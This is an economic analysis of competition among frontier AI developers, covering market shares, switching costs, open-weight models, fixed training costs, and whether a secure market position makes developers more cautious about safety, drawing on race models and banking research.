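Du's labels use the old HHI threshold of 2,500 rather than the current 1,800. An HHI of 4,558 is equivalent to about 2.2 equal-sized firms, and 2,086 to about 4.8.

OpenAI's decline accounts for the whole fall in the HHI. Du puts OpenAI's share at 65 per cent at the beginning and 34 per cent at the end, a drop that would have reduced the HHI by 3,069 points (65² − 34²) on its own. The HHI fell by only 2,472 points because other developers grew, including DeepSeek, which went from nothing to 13 per cent in 18 months. OpenAI could have lost share without losing customers, since the market grew so much that most of today's demand did not exist in 2023.

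These shares are difficult to check. The three datasets Du describes cover model prices and characteristics, but not sales. The result also depends on which products are counted in the same market. Demirer and colleagues found HHIs of 3,000 to 5,000 for several uses on OpenRouter, including programming and health, and almost 8,000 for translation. The HHI for all uses together was much lower because different developers led in different kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues do not claim that each use is a separate market in the legal sense, but a customer who needs translation may have fewer good options than the overall figure implies.

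Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, is another common source of market-share estimates. In its mid-2025 survey of technical managers, 11 per cent said they had changed provider in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Demirer and colleagues saw similar upgrading among Claude's users. But Menlo benefits if other investors believe that Anthropic is ahead and that its customers will stay, so its figures need support from sources with less at stake.

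### When Anthropic had to withdraw its best models

In June 2026, the American government unintentionally created a test of lock-in. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and they did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For 19 days, Anthropic's customers had to use its weaker models or switch to another company's.

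Ramp's records show no sign of a lasting loss of customers for Anthropic. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic rose from 41 per cent in May, before the withdrawal, to almost 44 per cent in July, after it, while OpenAI's share rose by only about one point. Spending on OpenAI then began to grow faster than spending on Anthropic in the third quarter, but Kharazian attributed this to the models' quality, price and data rules, not to the withdrawal.

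We cannot tell from these figures whether customers were locked in. If half of those who relied on the withdrawn models moved to OpenAI on June 13 and came back on July 1, they would all count as Anthropic customers in July, just as if they had spent the 19 days using an older Claude model. Many would also count in June, because they had already paid for part of the month.

Even customers who waited may not have been locked in for long. The retailer in the earlier example, which would have to spend $40,000 to switch providers once it had its tests, would be foolish to switch over a 19-day withdrawal, but would have more reason to if it expected the models to be gone for a year. In June nobody outside the government could be sure how long the withdrawal would last, so customers' decisions also depended on their guesses about politics. Those who already used a second developer could have moved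 their work immediately and with little risk.

Daily records of token use could show what customers did when the models were withdrawn. OpenRouter keeps such records for each account, but the ones that Borri and colleagues studied end in April 2026, about six weeks before the withdrawal. Records up to August would show whether accounts that had relied on the withdrawn models switched to older Claude models or to rivals, and how many went back in July. If most moved to rivals within a day or two and stayed there after the models returned, it would be hard to argue that switching costs keep customers of this kind with Anthropic.

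## High fixed costs, open weights and who can enter

If many customers can switch developers, cost is a more likely reason than loyalty that so few companies lead. Training a frontier model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million.

### Computing power, data and talent

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) distinguish the large fixed cost of training a general model from the smaller fixed cost of adapting it to a particular use and the low cost of running it. One model can edit text, plan holidays and check code, so a successful developer spreads the cost of training over many markets as well as many customers.

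Computing power is the largest part of that cost. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on it for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. Training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 took computing power worth about $130 million by one estimate and $192 million by another. If spending had kept tripling from the lower figure, a comparable frontier training run would cost about $3.5 billion in 2026.

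Newcomers also have more trouble getting data than the first developers did. By 2024, 79 per cent of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's web crawler, while Google and Meta could still train on material from their own platforms. Developers can replace some of the missing text with model-generated text, but that takes more computing power.

Skilled researchers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips and other skilled researchers, so a newcomer usually has to pay them extra to leave a leading developer. Those who leave take their knowledge with them, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did.

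Korinek and Vipra argue that as fixed costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and in 2024 they could not say whether it or the costs would grow faster.

### Why a larger market may hold no more firms

The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that a growing market may not support more firms. He separated costs that technology imposes, such as the price of a salt works, from costs that firms choose to make their products more attractive, such as advertising and research. In a study of 20 food and drink industries in six countries, he found that a large market could support many sellers of salt or sugar, but where advertising mattered, a few firms held much of the market even in the biggest countries.

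Suppose customers of frontier AI pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $15 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Four developers with equal shares would each get $15 billion and break even. If a fifth entered and the shares stayed equal, each would get only $12 billion, and all five would lose money.

A bigger market gives each developer a reason to spend more, so growth may not increase the number of developers the market can support. If the market's margin doubled to $120 billion and the cost of staying at the frontier did not change, the market could support eight developers. Suppose, however, that when all four current developers spend the same amount, one that spends 1 per cent more wins an extra quarter of a percentage point of the market. At $15 billion each, the extra spending costs $150 million and the extra customers are worth $150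 million, so no developer gains by raising its budget. When the market doubles, those customers are worth $300 million, so every developer spends more to win them and none gains share. Spending stops rising when each developer spends $30 billion a year, and the market can then support only four, though not necessarily the same four.

The number of firms that can survive depends on how strongly customers respond to quality. If many were content with a cheaper, weaker model, extra research would win fewer of them, so developers would spend less on it and more firms could survive. The argument also requires better quality to come mainly from fixed spending. This is only partly true of AI, because a developer can also improve answers by letting the model reason for longer, which adds to the cost of each answer sold. A company with a modest research budget can improve quality somewhat this way.

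### Where the margin comes from

The $60 billion in the example is what remains after the developers compete on price, and each additional developer is likely to reduce it. Suppose three developers would share $50 billion, but a fourth would push prices down until only $40 billion was left. Each of the three would get almost $17 billion, enough to pay for $15 billion of research, but each of four would get only $10 billion. Stronger price competition therefore leaves room for fewer firms. In the extreme case of the Bertrand paradox, two firms would be enough to eliminate the margin, so only a monopolist could pay for its research.

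In 2024, people comparing answers from OpenAI's best model and Google's would have preferred OpenAI's only about 55 per cent of the time, according to the ratings Korinek and Vipra used. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the early years of internet platforms, when many companies accepted losses because each hoped to be one of the few survivors. Under those conditions, the number of developers depends more on how long investors will wait for profits than on how many developers the market can support.

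Anthropic's cost of serving customers has since fallen sharply as a share of revenue. According to Kahn, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, and another $9.7 billion on computing for research. Kahn's growth rates imply that serving customers took about 88 cents of each dollar a year earlier, when revenue was about $1.2 billion and serving costs were about $1 billion. Price competition has therefore not kept Anthropic's prices near its running costs, although the company warns investors that it may have to lower its prices.

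Higher revenue makes a given research budget easier to cover. By the same figures, Anthropic had almost $14 billion left for research, staff and everything else after paying to serve its customers. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue and the same serving cost per dollar of revenue would have had $1.4 billion. If it had also spent $9.7 billion on research computing, as Anthropic did, it would have lost more than $8 billion in six months. But Anthropic chose to spend that much, and a newcomer may need far less. If Sutton is right, research budgets of this size are partly a result of Anthropic's growth.

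Porter's warning about incumbents with high fixed costs applies here too. Anthropic has committed to pay as much as $750 billion for computing, including chip leases. If demand fell short, it would still have to pay for idle machines, so an entrant that took its customers could expect a price war.

### Newcomers at the frontier

Several companies have entered despite these costs. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked among those of the top three developers. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the market is open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". High fixed costs evidently do not keep out very rich entrants, but few people can do what Musk did, and xAI also had a close relationship with his social network, X.

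Such an entrant can also recover some of its spending by renting out its data centres. Anthropic has agreed to buy computing from suppliers including Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI.

Other entrants gave up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had trained its own models, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was a large part of the reason.

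The final training run may be a smaller obstacle to entry than most people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026 would have been enough for about 70 such runs.

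Anthropic's largest models may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Even three times as much would cost only about $420 million on the same assumptions.

A newcomer might not be able to match Claude for $140 million, because it would first have to learn how. Most research computing probably goes to experiments, abandoned attempts and models not yet on sale. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), which adds that developers usually keep training figures secret for competitive reasons. Better methods lower training costs for any developer that knows them. While they stay secret, they are one of Porter's advantages independent of size, and an entrant has to rediscover them or hire someone who knows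 them.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending only about $5.6 million on computing to train the base model for R1, which it released in January 2025. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts have disputed how cheap the model was.

Moonshot is a more recent example. Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model ranked third in the world on a broad index of tests when it came out in July 2026. Moonshot's revenue was then running at about $300 million a year, less than Anthropic took in every four days in the first half of 2026. So a company can train a nearly leading model without a large customer base if investors will pay for it. But within days of the release, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

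Share prices suggest that investors expected Moonshot's Kimi K3 to hurt other small developers most. In the days around its release, the Chinese developer Zhipu lost 35 per cent of its value and its compatriot MiniMax lost 17 per cent, while Alphabet, Google's parent, lost 6.5 per cent. Taboga argues that Zhipu and MiniMax sold much the same thing as Moonshot and lacked the other products and established customers that protect a company like Google. The evidence is only suggestive, because investors were also reacting to company results, a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

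### Open weights and the companies that host them

Moonshot also publishes its models' weights, so it cannot withdraw or slow down a copy that customers run themselves or through an independent host. A developer can set conditions in the licence, as Meta did when it excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users, but such conditions rarely affect ordinary customers.

Customers can also change host, which is much cheaper than changing model. The retailer in the earlier example could keep its prompts, tests and any fine-tuned weights. It would mainly have to pay $12,000 for a new security review and check that the new host ran the model properly. Its other switching costs tie it to the model, and no single company controls who may run the model.

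Many companies compete to host open-weight models because they do not have to recover the cost of training. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes hosts such as Groq, Cerebras and Together AI, which compete on price and speed. Much of their software is free to use, and competition keeps prices close to the cost of computing. Hosting can still be a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice the volume that OpenAI's API had handled in late March.

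Open weights make it easy to start selling AI, but someone still has to pay to develop the next model. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising. Nvidia also publishes models, and it sells the chips that run them. Moonshot has no such business, so it depends more on investors and on selling its own service before and after it releases the weights. If independent developers ran out of money, buyers could keep the models they already had, but these would gradually become outdated.

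A company can also enter by improving someone else's open model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Later training can make a big difference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of finished models' abilities. An entrant that starts from an open model can skip the first stage and spend its money on later training.

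Cheap open models limit what closed developers can charge. If a host charges $1 for a task and a closed model's answer is worth $3 more to the customer, the closed developer can charge almost $4. If the next open model narrows the difference to 50 cents, the closed developer can charge only about $1.50. Suppose this halved the total margin in the example of the four developers, to $30 billion. All four could survive if each cut its research spending to $7.5 billion. But if staying ahead of the open models still cost each developer $15 billion, the margin could support only two. Competition from open models could lower prices and leave fewer companies training closed ones.

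### How far open models are behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag in days. For each major open model, Raschka takes its score on an index of tests and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high:

| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
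| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Its lag had grown by 29 days since November 4 simply because that much time had passed. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are similar. Nagle and Yue found that open models took three to six months to catch up in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but the research group Epoch AI also estimates about four months.

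A lag of a few months suggests that the leaders cannot keep a technical advantage for long. Korinek and Vipra describe how that could change if a developer uses its better models to speed up its own research, which gives it still better models, until nobody can catch up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement. Raschka's figures show no steady widening of the gap since 2024, but they include only models on public sale, and a developer whose research was accelerating might keep its best model to itself for a while.

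### Why buyers pay more for closed models

Open models' low prices did not win them much business at first. Nagle and Yue studied purchases through OpenRouter in 2025 and found that closed models cost about six times as much per token, yet processed 80 per cent of the tokens and earned over 95 per cent of the revenue. Their benchmark advantage was only about 10 per cent, and some customers chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and scored higher. Nagle and Yue estimate that using open models in such cases would have saved buyers $24.8 billion across the market in 2025, though they extrapolated from less than 1 per cent of it. They suggest switching costs, brand, trust and lack of information as possible reasons, but could not separate these with their data.

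Prices per token also exaggerate the difference in cost, at least for some models. Kimi K3's listed price was 30 per cent of Claude Fable 5's, but Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the same tests. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, running the whole set of tests with Kimi K3 cost 43 per cent as much as with Claude Fable 5 and 71 per cent as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

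Switching costs alone could not sustain a sixfold price difference for a sizable customer. The retailer spends $30,000 a month, so an equally good model at a sixth of the price would save it $25,000 a month. Even its first move, at $65,000, would pay for itself in less than three months. Lindy, the start-up that reportedly left Claude for DeepSeek, had millions of dollars to gain. But a small firm that spends $300 a month and would need $5,000 of a programmer's time to switch would take 20 months to recover the cost, so it might reasonably stay with its current model.

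Small differences in quality can justify a large difference in price when a model has to complete many steps. Suppose a closed model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and an open one 98 per cent. The closed model will then finish a 50-step task without a mistake 61 per cent of the time, and the open one 36 per cent. If the tokens for each task cost $1.00 with the closed model and $0.17 with the open one, and an employee's time to repair a failed task costs $5, the closed model is cheaper overall, at an average of $2.98 per task compared with $3.35.

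Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a model trained on another model's answers. Taboga explains that such a model learns from situations the stronger model encountered, but its own mistakes take it into situations it has never seen, where it may not recover. This could explain why some buyers preferred closed models with lower scores, although nobody seems to have measured how much of the premium it accounts for.

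Customers also pay for reliability and speed. At release, Kimi K3 produced fewer than half as many tokens per second as Fable 5. But speed and reliability depend largely on the company running the model. Once the weights are public, a better-equipped host can offer a better service, so these problems should matter less over time.

Trust is harder for a host to supply. A bank or hospital may need a supplier it can sue and guarantees about where its data will go, and a downloaded file comes with neither. A host can sign a contract and keep the data in the customer's country, which removes much of the worry about Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, but it cannot easily show that a model has no hidden faults from its training. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in 2025, so some public bodies could not use them. Such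 concerns probably explain less of the premium on OpenRouter, whose customers already send their data through an extra company.

Later usage suggests that customers on OpenRouter had paid more for closed models mainly because those models were better. When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI was charging about 27 times as much for o1-preview. Yet the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens that month and 62 per cent a year later. By July 2026 their share had fallen to 23 per cent. Cloutier and colleagues think R1 was of little use for paid work, whereas the open models of mid-2026 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

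The four developers' closed models still processed nearly three times as many tokens in July as in January, while usage of everyone else's models grew almost sixteenfold. Customers may have left existing work where it was and given new work to cheaper models, as one would expect if switching costs were moderate. They may also have kept the hardest tasks on the best models. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, their 23 per cent of the tokens would bring in about 64 per cent of the revenue.

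Amazon's Ergo may help separate trust from the other explanations. It came out within a month of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so few customers were already tied to either, and any host can run both. Ergo is almost three months further behind than Kimi, so American companies that choose it at a similar price would be giving up some quality for a supplier they trust.

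## Whether a secure market position would make a developer more careful

A developer with rivals close behind has a reason to release its next model before testing is finished. If its customers could not easily switch to a rival, it could spend longer on testing. People usually worry about lock-in because it raises prices, but by this reasoning it might also make AI safer.

The argument has four steps:

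1. Competition rewards a developer for releasing a model early.
2. A developer whose customers will stay anyway loses less by waiting.
3. A developer with a durable position has more future profit to lose if its model causes a serious accident.
4. A durable position therefore makes a developer more careful.

The first three steps are plausible, with some exceptions. The fourth does not follow from them, because lock-in also affects how much a developer would lose from an accident and how much it gains by winning customers early.

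### When it pays to release early

Suppose a developer has a new model ready and could either release it now or spend three more months on safety tests. A developer that cared only about profit would release it now if

g > p·(1 − k)·V

Here g is the extra profit from releasing now, and p is the chance of a serious accident that the tests would have prevented. V is the present value of the developer's future profits, and k is the share of V that would survive the accident. The right-hand side is the developer's expected loss from skipping the tests.

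V depends on how long the profit lasts. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a profit of $10 billion a year is worth $100 billion if it lasts for ever, but about $17 billion if rivals end it after two years.

The table assumes that g is $1 billion and p is 2 per cent:

| Developer's position | V | k | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable, but an accident would destroy it | $100 billion | 0 | $2 billion | Wait |
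| Short-lived | $20 billion | 0 | $0.4 billion | Release |
| Durable, and most customers would stay after an accident | $100 billion | 0.6 | $0.8 billion | Release |

The first two rows illustrate the argument that a secure market position makes a developer more careful. The third developer's position is as valuable as the first's, but it releases early because lock-in would protect most of its profits even after an accident. With these numbers, a developer worth $100 billion stops waiting once k exceeds 0.5.

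The value of k therefore depends on why a position is durable. Customers who stay because they trust the developer may leave after an accident, which would make k low. But many customers will remain after an accident if they stay because moving would take months of work or because nobody else has a model as good.

Lock-in also changes g, in two opposite ways. Part of g is the profit from customers who would otherwise leave for a rival during the three months of tests. Lock-in reduces this part, which is the second step of the argument. The other part is the profit from new customers, and lock-in increases it because customers are worth more if they cannot easily leave later. If lock-in raised g from $1 billion to $3 billion, even the developer in the first row would release early. Firms offer bargains to new customers for the same reason. This incentive is probably strong in frontier AI,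 where many buyers are choosing a supplier for the first time.

A bigger developer may also gain more from an early release because it can sell the new model to more people. If the gain g is always 1 per cent of the developer's value V, a developer worth $20 billion gains only $0.2 billion by hurrying, so it waits, as the developer worth $100 billion does. V then cancels out of the inequality, so a more valuable position makes no difference to the decision.

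### How competition wears down precautions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the usual reason why competition might make developers less careful, which is that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

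In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. Unlike mere business rivals, teams may also dislike each other's success, and enmity, e, measures how much. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own capability or the other's, μ and e both equal 1, and both teams have chosen a safety level of s = 0.5. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5, so it gains 0.005. But if it wins, which happens half the time, its AI is 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.005. Neither team therefore has a reason to change, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

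With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so lower safety costs it less. The teams keep cutting until s is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The general formula for the risk is

1 − μ/(e·n)

as long as μ is smaller than e·n. Halving the enmity to 0.5 removes the risk entirely with two teams and reduces it to 60 per cent with five.

A team that knows it is well ahead can take more precautions and still win. When capabilities are public and e is 1, the winner's level of safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.8 means 20 per cent. This supports the second step of the argument, but only for a technical lead, which a developer with captive customers and an ordinary AI system does not have. Large leads are also uncommon in the model. With two teams the average lead is only a third, so making capabilities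 public raises the overall risk from 50 to 67 per cent.

Real developers do not always gain by being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a later entrant can use the first company's research and knows more about the market. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition causes premature release when the first mover has an advantage, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A firm in that position has a negative g and loses nothing by waiting.

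Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, since they too gain from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm that unsafe products cause. If so, a developer can be careful even when competition leaves its market position insecure.

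### A durable position is worth racing for

No frontier developer currently has a secure lead, so the prospect of lock-in affects developers still competing for one. The longer the winner's position would last, the more each developer gains by hurrying.

Gan (2026) quantifies this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three labs crossing the dangerous period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

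A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the risk by enough. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, which is close to probability when it is small. If one rule set the same pace for all the labs, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 per cent, which just pays for receiving their profits later. A lab acting alone requires

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. The contest for the prize accounts for most of it.

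In Gan's main example, the prize is half of the industry's value, the labs finish in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. That chance would fall to 49 per cent if the prize were a quarter of the industry's value and rise to 81 per cent if it were three-quarters. Stronger lock-in would presumably make the prize larger.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the danger from real developers. Gan took the 75 per cent from a published scenario, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that figure. The contest matters less when the danger is smaller. In a version where full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 per cent in the main example.

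Fear of a shared catastrophe may not slow a race. The release inequality assumes that a developer avoids the risk by waiting, but waiting does not protect the developer if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model and an accident with that model would ruin everybody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines a race of this kind in which the winner takes nearly everything. Players release early even when they expect a net loss from doing so. Sharing enough of the prize with the losers deters them, but making the catastrophe worse does not.

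*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about market size. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to be first to build AGI, usually taken to mean AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Once the market is large enough, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected value. Splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed, so merging firms can help in some cases. This supports having fewer developers, but it doesn't by itself support making it harder for customers to leave them.

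### Careful leaders and reckless followers

A developer that is ahead may slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their pace of development at any time. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

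If the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both do better by keeping to the pace of safety research ("pacing") when the yearly risk from racing exceeds the profit growth they would give up. For example, if profits would grow by 20 per cent a year with racing and 10 per cent with pacing, both prefer pacing once the risk is above 10 per cent a year. Each may still be tempted to break away. In the model, the firms may therefore either race or pace at intermediate levels of risk, depending on what each expects the other to do, and permanent racing is ruled out only when the risk is high.

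In the pacing outcome, the leading firm goes a certain distance beyond the threshold and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower races throughout. Firms that place more weight on future profits are more likely to pace themselves, which supports the third step of the argument. But the leader in this model pauses because it would lose everything in a disaster. If customers stayed loyal after a disaster, it would have less reason to pause.

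An experiment with human players also found more caution among leaders. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and those who were behind in the race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants also chose it often in every version of the game, including the one with the highest risk to themselves. The stakes were modest, so the result is weak evidence of how a company's board would act, but it suggests that one developer's secure position could make the others more reckless.

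A careful leader can remove only part of the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. In Gan's main example, if one of the three labs slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three slowed to that pace, it would fall to 6 per cent.

### Reputation as a bond

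The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made the classic argument for the third step in 1981. A firm that charges more than its costs stands to lose a stream of extra profit if customers find out that it has cheated them on quality. It therefore keeps its promise of quality if that future profit is worth more than the money it could save by cheating once.

In the release inequality, V is the value a developer puts at risk by being careless, and k is the part of it that the developer would keep because customers stay. A large V therefore makes a developer careful only if customers notice carelessness and can leave. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly suggests that the loss of users' trust could be a stronger incentive than short-term competition, but adds that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

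Customers may not notice carelessness until something goes wrong. A model released after three months of extra tests can look exactly like one released without them. Askell and colleagues expect most customers to have little information about how safe a complex model is. An incumbent's reputation for safety may therefore reflect luck as much as careful practice.

Askell and colleagues say in one footnote that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. But in another, they say that a company that could keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop its products responsibly, though it would still have some. The incentives would be weaker because customers would have no safer rival to switch to.

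Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a strong market position can survive fatal accidents. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing lost more than $20 billion. But airlines had trained their pilots on the 737, and Airbus, the only other large supplier, had already sold years of production of its competing aircraft. By 2021 airlines were again ordering hundreds of MAXs. Boeing's position also hadn't kept it from hurrying. Congressional investigators found that it had been under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo.

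Business customers may do more for AI safety than the public can, because a model's mistakes cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes and can reduce them with more safety training. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from the others.

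Competition among the agencies therefore leads them to do more safety training than would maximise their industry's profit. Tsoy's formulas imply about 29 per cent more if there are three agencies, their services are moderately close substitutes, and doubling the training data halves the mistakes. However, competition does not always increase the total amount of safety training, because it also reduces the profits that pay for it.

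In Tsoy's model, even a provider with no competitor may invest too little in safety. It bargains with its customers over fees, so they keep part of the value of its safety work. Suppose it captures half of the benefit, charges flat fees, and needs four times as much safety data to double that benefit. It may then collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

In Tsoy's analysis, a provider with more bargaining power invests more in its model. Lock-in would probably increase that power, so a secure position has an advantage that the release inequality leaves out. This advantage applies to everyday errors, which customers can observe and put a price on, but Tsoy does not model catastrophes.

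### The dispute about banks

Economists have argued for decades about whether banks protected from competition are safer. The question resembles the one about AI because a bank's owners do not bear all the losses when it fails. Deposit insurance pays the depositors, which may tempt owners to take more risk.

Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that limits on competition had once kept American banks cautious. A licence to operate in a protected market was valuable, and a bank that failed would lose it. As states and the federal government relaxed these limits, the licences became less valuable, so banks had less to lose. Among the large banks Keeley studied, those with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

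John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in 2005 that this theory ignored the borrowers. A bank with few competitors charges more for loans, and a business that owes more interest has a reason to take on riskier projects, because safe ones may not earn enough to be worthwhile. More borrowers then default, and the bank becomes less safe. Boyd, De Nicoló and Abu Al Jalal tested this on about 2,500 American banks and a similar number in 134 other countries, and found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure.

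Both effects may be present. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo showed in 2010 that lower interest rates make borrowers safer but also reduce what a bank earns from loans that do not default, which it needs to cover its losses on loans that do. In their model, a bank's risk of failure can fall when competition first increases, then rise as competition becomes more intense.

Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine studied banking crises in 69 countries between 1980 and 1997. Crises were less common where a few banks held most of the market, and also where the law placed fewer restrictions on competition. Because concentration and protection from competition were associated with opposite results, there is good reason to distinguish a concentrated market from a secure market position in AI too.

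Keeley's mechanism applies fairly directly to AI, since V is the developer's equivalent of a valuable licence. But a bank that fails usually loses its licence, whereas a developer might keep most of its customers after an accident. Part of the caution Keeley measured may also depend on regulators, who examine banks regularly and require them to hold capital.

Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism could also have a counterpart in AI. In Tsoy's model, firms with higher running costs sell less and do less safety training of their own. If a dominant developer raised its prices, its customers might therefore have less reason to check their chatbots. Nobody appears to have measured this, and customers could also respond to high prices by using the model for fewer tasks.

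### Harm to outsiders

The losses discussed so far fall on the developer. A serious accident could also hurt people who never bought the product, such as patients in a hospital whose computers stop working after an AI-assisted attack.

Suppose the accident in the first example would do $5 trillion of damage to outsiders. At a 2 per cent chance, the expected damage is $100 billion. The developer with the durable position has an expected loss of its own of $2 billion, and the one with the short-lived position has $0.4 billion. The durable position therefore gives a developer five times as much reason to be careful, but that developer still ignores about 98 per cent of the total expected cost.

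The gap is just as large if one asks how small the risk must be before a developer accepts it. With $1 billion to gain, the developer worth $20 billion releases early unless p is at least 5 per cent. The developer worth $100 billion does so unless p is at least 1 per cent. If it also had to count the damage to outsiders, a risk of 0.02 per cent would be enough to make it wait. (This leaves out what customers would gain from having the model three months sooner.)

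Courts could reduce k by making a developer pay for some of the damage, because it would then owe money even if every customer stayed. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and Askell and colleagues warn that this limit may lead companies to give too little weight to catastrophic failures. Full liability would raise the third developer's expected loss to at most $2 billion, the same as the first developer's in the table. A secure developer does have an advantage here, because it has more money to pay with.

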